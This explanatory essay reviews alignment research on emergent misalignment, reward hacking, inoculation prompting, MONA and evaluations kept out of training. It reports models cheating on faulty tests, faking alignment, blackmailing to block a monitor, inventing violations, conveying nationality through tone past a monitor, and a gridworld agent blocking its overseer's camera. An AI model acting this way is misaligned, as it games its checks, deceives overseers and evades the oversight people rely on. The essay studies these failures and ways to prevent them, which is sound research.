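Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original example from 2025, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

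Reward hacking can have the same effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

The experiment used 103 programming problems with tests that had been altered to be wrong. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as stopping the program before the tests ran, or recognising each test and returning the expected answer. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

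Jose and Stastny then looked for misbehaviour in other settings. In one scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its role if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules. It can invent a violation. In another, it can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitor that would detect misalignment. An automated auditor called Petri supplied 101 more scenarios, which a judge scored on eight measures. The overall score is the average of ten results, one from each of the first two scenarios and eight from Petri, and a higher score is worse.

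| Training | Learns to cheat | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests | Yes | 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs |
| Faulty tests, with a prompt that permits cheating | Yes | Close to that of models that never learned to cheat |
| Same problems, with the loopholes closed | No | Low |
| Documents that approve of cheating, then faulty tests | Yes | 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs |

Misalignment rose at about the time the models began to cheat, and did not rise in runs where they never learned to cheat. This supports Shah's warning that a mistaken reward can instil the wrong motives. The damage went beyond his example of the robot that comes to value pictures of diamonds, because rewards for passing tests made models more willing to deceive and blackmail people. But Turner had claimed only that occasional mistakes would do little harm. The tests here were wrong throughout, so the experiment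 doesn't show whether that claim is true.

### Permission to cheat

The second row of the table is the most encouraging for Turner. Jose and Stastny used a technique called inoculation prompting. They kept the faulty tests and the rewards, but added a line to the training prompt saying that passing the tests was the only goal and that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still learned to cheat but showed little of the wider misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported the same result. However, Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

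Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals.

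Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. A simple model with two choices shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers in Spanish, and $z$ the internal score that it gives Spanish relative to English. Training on a Spanish answer raises $z$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

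Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time without the instruction and 95 per cent of the time with it. The push towards Spanish is then 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, or about twenty times weaker. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model still learns them.

Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a small Qwen model that someone called Bob answers in Spanish. They then used "You are Bob" as an inoculation prompt, and it worked about as well as the direct instruction. The same method worked less well with Alice, whom the model had learned to associate with capitals, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

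In reinforcement learning, the prompt is part of the situation in which a reward strengthens an action. A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, while one that cheats without it is doing something it has learned to associate with bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny suggest that this association comes from the model's pretraining text. The grader gives the same reward in both cases, but the model learns different things from it, as one would expect from Turner's comparison of reward to a chisel.

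Inoculation can also reduce the cheating itself if the training prompt describes that cheating. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed one visible test by hard-coding the answer. Each training prompt asked for code that passed the visible test or worked only on that test. With two of the four prompts, the model became better at writing correct programs than before training, even though every example it saw was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, worked much less well. When Tan and colleagues instead inoculated a model against malice in general while training it on insecure code, the model showed little wider misalignment but still wrote insecure code.

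The trainers therefore have to know what they want to prevent. This is easier than building a grader that catches every instance, because a one-sentence instruction can cover thousands of training examples. But the instruction offers little protection against cheating that nobody has thought of. Its wording can also matter. Wichers and colleagues tried to prevent a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers by telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct. This worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct. In two of their four settings, early results suggested that the protection weakened as training continued.

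### Values from documents and demonstrations

An inoculation prompt helps only if the developer controls the later training. Jose and Stastny asked whether they could give a model a lasting attitude before that training. They generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, trained the model on them, and then trained it with the faulty tests.

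The model seemed to accept the idea. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended its view in debates and rated its own cheating more favourably. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than a model trained without the documents (last row of the table). Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment. The documents also caused some misalignment before reinforcement learning, mainly in the blackmail scenario.

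A second set of about 19,000 documents did shape later training. These described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Training on the documents alone had little effect, as did learning to cheat alone, but a model that went through both gave consequence-based answers to ethical questions much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but, in the amounts tested, were not very effective at overriding an old one.

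Turner's diamond plan relies on values that form early and withstand later training, so the failure of the first set counts somewhat against it. But the documents taught the model an opinion about cheating, which may be less durable than a value that has guided thousands of rewarded actions. Jose and Stastny also used only one model, and far less text than a developer might use to teach a model its principles.

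Training on demonstrations of good behaviour can leave some misalignment that the usual test questions miss. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Its misalignment almost disappeared on the usual test questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41 per cent.

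Mixing insecure code with good conversations left a larger problem. GPT-4o trained on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent good conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the usual questions, but 22.3 per cent of the time when asked for the Python format. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because it depends on the prompt resembling the bad training data in some way. In another test, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. It gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

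Charles Foster warned in 2022 that an AI might learn a value in one context and not apply it in another. Here, good demonstrations seem to have taught the models to behave well in ordinary conversation, but the models still behaved badly in contexts that resembled the original training.

### Correct grades and wrong reasons

Inoculation suggests that a faulty grader need not ruin a model's values. Conversely, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) asked in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* whether a model can learn to cheat when every answer it trains on is honest.

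Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. They told it to pass the tests, even by writing special code for the incorrect ones, or it would get no reward. It cheated 28 per cent of the time. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, which they checked with a language model and partly by hand, leaving 146 examples. They then removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompts and trained the model on these examples.

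On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than it had before training. A control model, trained on its own honest answers with the prompt unchanged, cheated less often. The increase was probably because of the written reasoning that came before each answer. Half of these reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them and 20 per cent noted that one was wrong. In one example, the model considered working around the incorrect tests but then wrote the correct function. Training on such examples taught the model to think about cheating when nobody had encouraged it.

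As with the robot that makes real diamonds because it likes transparent rocks, accurate grading of results was not enough to produce good behaviour.

Turner had suggested this might happen and counted the result as a success for his view that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it. A commenter thought the experiment supported only the weaker claim that training on written reasoning makes similar reasoning more likely. Turner's older claim was about the hidden computations that produce an action. The commenter argued that training could strengthen whichever computation most easily produces the same words, even if a different one produced them the first time.

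The experiment also used fine-tuning on selected examples instead of reinforcement learning, and it didn't test training on the answers without the reasoning. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, though, removing the encouragement from the prompt led to more cheating than leaving it in. Azarbal and colleagues say this procedure is almost certainly not why current frontier models cheat.

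Their procedure, which they call recontextualisation, trains a model on answers as if they had come from a different prompt. Here the training prompt was more innocent than the one that had produced the answers, and cheating increased. Inoculation makes the training prompt less innocent instead. Tan and colleagues cite another 2025 study by Azarbal, Turner and others, which used recontextualisation this way during reinforcement learning and found that it can reduce reward hacking.

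Shah could reply that a grader that also looked at the reasoning would have rejected the suspicious examples. That would count as accurate evaluation in his sense, although the grader would have to do more than judge programs. A commenter, apparently one of the authors, noted that the result makes it tempting to penalise suspicious reasoning, which many researchers consider a forbidden technique. A model trained that way could learn to hide its intentions.

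### Rewarding one step at a time

Another approach limits what the agent can gain from an imperfect grader. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Shah as senior author, does this by changing the time horizon over which training optimizes. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action partly because of the rewards that come later. An agent can therefore learn to take a step that earns nothing now but lets it fool the grader in ten steps' time. MONA counts only two things for each step: the immediate reward $r^I_i$, and the overseer's approval $r^A_i$, which is her estimate of how useful the step will be later. If $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, the change is

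$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad r^I_i + r^A_i$$

The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step. Farquhar and colleagues say this has a similar aim to Christiano's approval-directed agents.

One of their tests uses a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees this. The agent gets 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 at every step. It can also block the camera's view with a box, which lets it push both boxes in.

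Suppose the honest plan takes 10 steps and the trick takes 40. The honest plan earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, and the trick earns 2 − 0.40 = 1.60. An agent that maximises total reward will block the camera, and would do so as long as the trick took fewer than 100 more steps than the honest plan.

When a MONA agent considers pushing a box towards the camera, it counts the immediate loss of 0.01 and the overseer's approval, but not the later reward from a second box. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that does the task properly, so a step that leads away from the honest plan gets less approval than one that continues it. The agent pushes a single box into the hole. The overseer can discourage blocking the camera without knowing that it can be blocked, as long as she sees no use in moving a box there.

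When the researchers trained the agent to look further ahead, it learned to block the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look a little further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range of lookahead in which it did the task without cheating.

They also tested MONA on a language model that reviews invented loan applications. The model first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten version. In the data, the correct decision matches the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and always matches the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with suspicion, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost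 nothing. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still avoided mentioning it explicitly and still conveyed it indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, and in this case that tendency mattered more than whether the monitor's reward had the right sign.

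MONA almost always lowers measured reward. In the loan task, the MONA model did roughly as well as it could without using nationality. The ordinary model scored higher by using it, so the MONA model's lower score is intended. In a programming task where the model wrote its own tests first, MONA also led to less measured reward, but the resulting programs did better on tests the model had not written.

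The more serious drawback is that the agent can miss good plans the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues think current systems probably don't need MONA, and that it would be most useful for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

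MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. A model can still write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, which is one of the cheats that Jose and Stastny's models learned. The overseer must also predict how useful each step will be, instead of judging it by its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what another, fixed model did with the rewritten loan application, the trained model learned to influence that model through its tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. So under MONA the overseer doesn't have to detect a trick spread over many steps, but she still has to grade each step in a way that the agent can't exploit.

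### Evaluations kept out of training

Trainers need some way to tell whether any of these methods worked. They can use an evaluation whose scores they keep out of training, so that training doesn't teach the model to exploit the evaluation's errors.

Automated alignment research shows how this can work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that propose training methods and data to correct known failures in other models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents try to improve several public safety benchmarks at once without making the model less capable. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an earlier agent of this kind.

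Anthropic used its Claude model as the researcher and reports improvements on all ten failures it tried to correct. For deception, Claude's methods closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent.

The automated researcher itself searches for high scores, trying many methods and keeping the best, so the optimiser's curse applies to its results on the benchmarks it uses. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by also testing the best methods on Petri and on benchmarks withheld from the search, much like valuing a chosen option with a second, independent set of estimates. The gains persisted on these tests, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had worked on.

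But the benchmarks existed because people already knew about these failures. A withheld benchmark for deception can show that a method only taught the model to pass the first deception benchmark, but it may miss a new kind of misbehaviour that neither covers.

An evaluation can also miss a known failure by testing for it in the wrong context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that described this behaviour. When they then asked it unrelated questions with the same prompt, about 12 per cent of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and about 22 per cent if it had trained on another model's. The first case is closer to reinforcement learning, where a model also learns from its own answers. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment with slightly different prompts,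 including one that asked for right answers.

In a separate experiment, they trained models to answer some questions as Hitler would, using an inoculation prompt that asked them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but almost always did with the inoculation prompt. Some did so even when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

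Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts, only ten of which resemble the faulty training data, and the model misbehaves on 22 per cent of prompts like those ten. The developer should expect about two failures, an overall rate of 0.2 per cent, and has an 8 per cent chance of seeing none. If most users give the model tasks like those ten, it will misbehave on roughly a fifth of those tasks. With Jose and Stastny's documents, the evaluations were misleading for a different reason. The model gave the intended opinions when they questioned it, but its answers didn't predict how it would change when it learned to cheat.

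An evaluation also loses its independence if developers use it to decide which models to keep. If each flawed model has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck and developers try 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Developers therefore need evaluations for the final check that they haven't already used to select models.

A final evaluation can still be useful with many more errors than a grader that a capable agent is trying to exploit, provided the model isn't trying to pass the evaluation. That condition may not hold. Late in its training, o3 often remarked that its alignment was being tested. A model that recognises an evaluation and wants to pass it will look for answers that score well, even if it was never trained on the scores.
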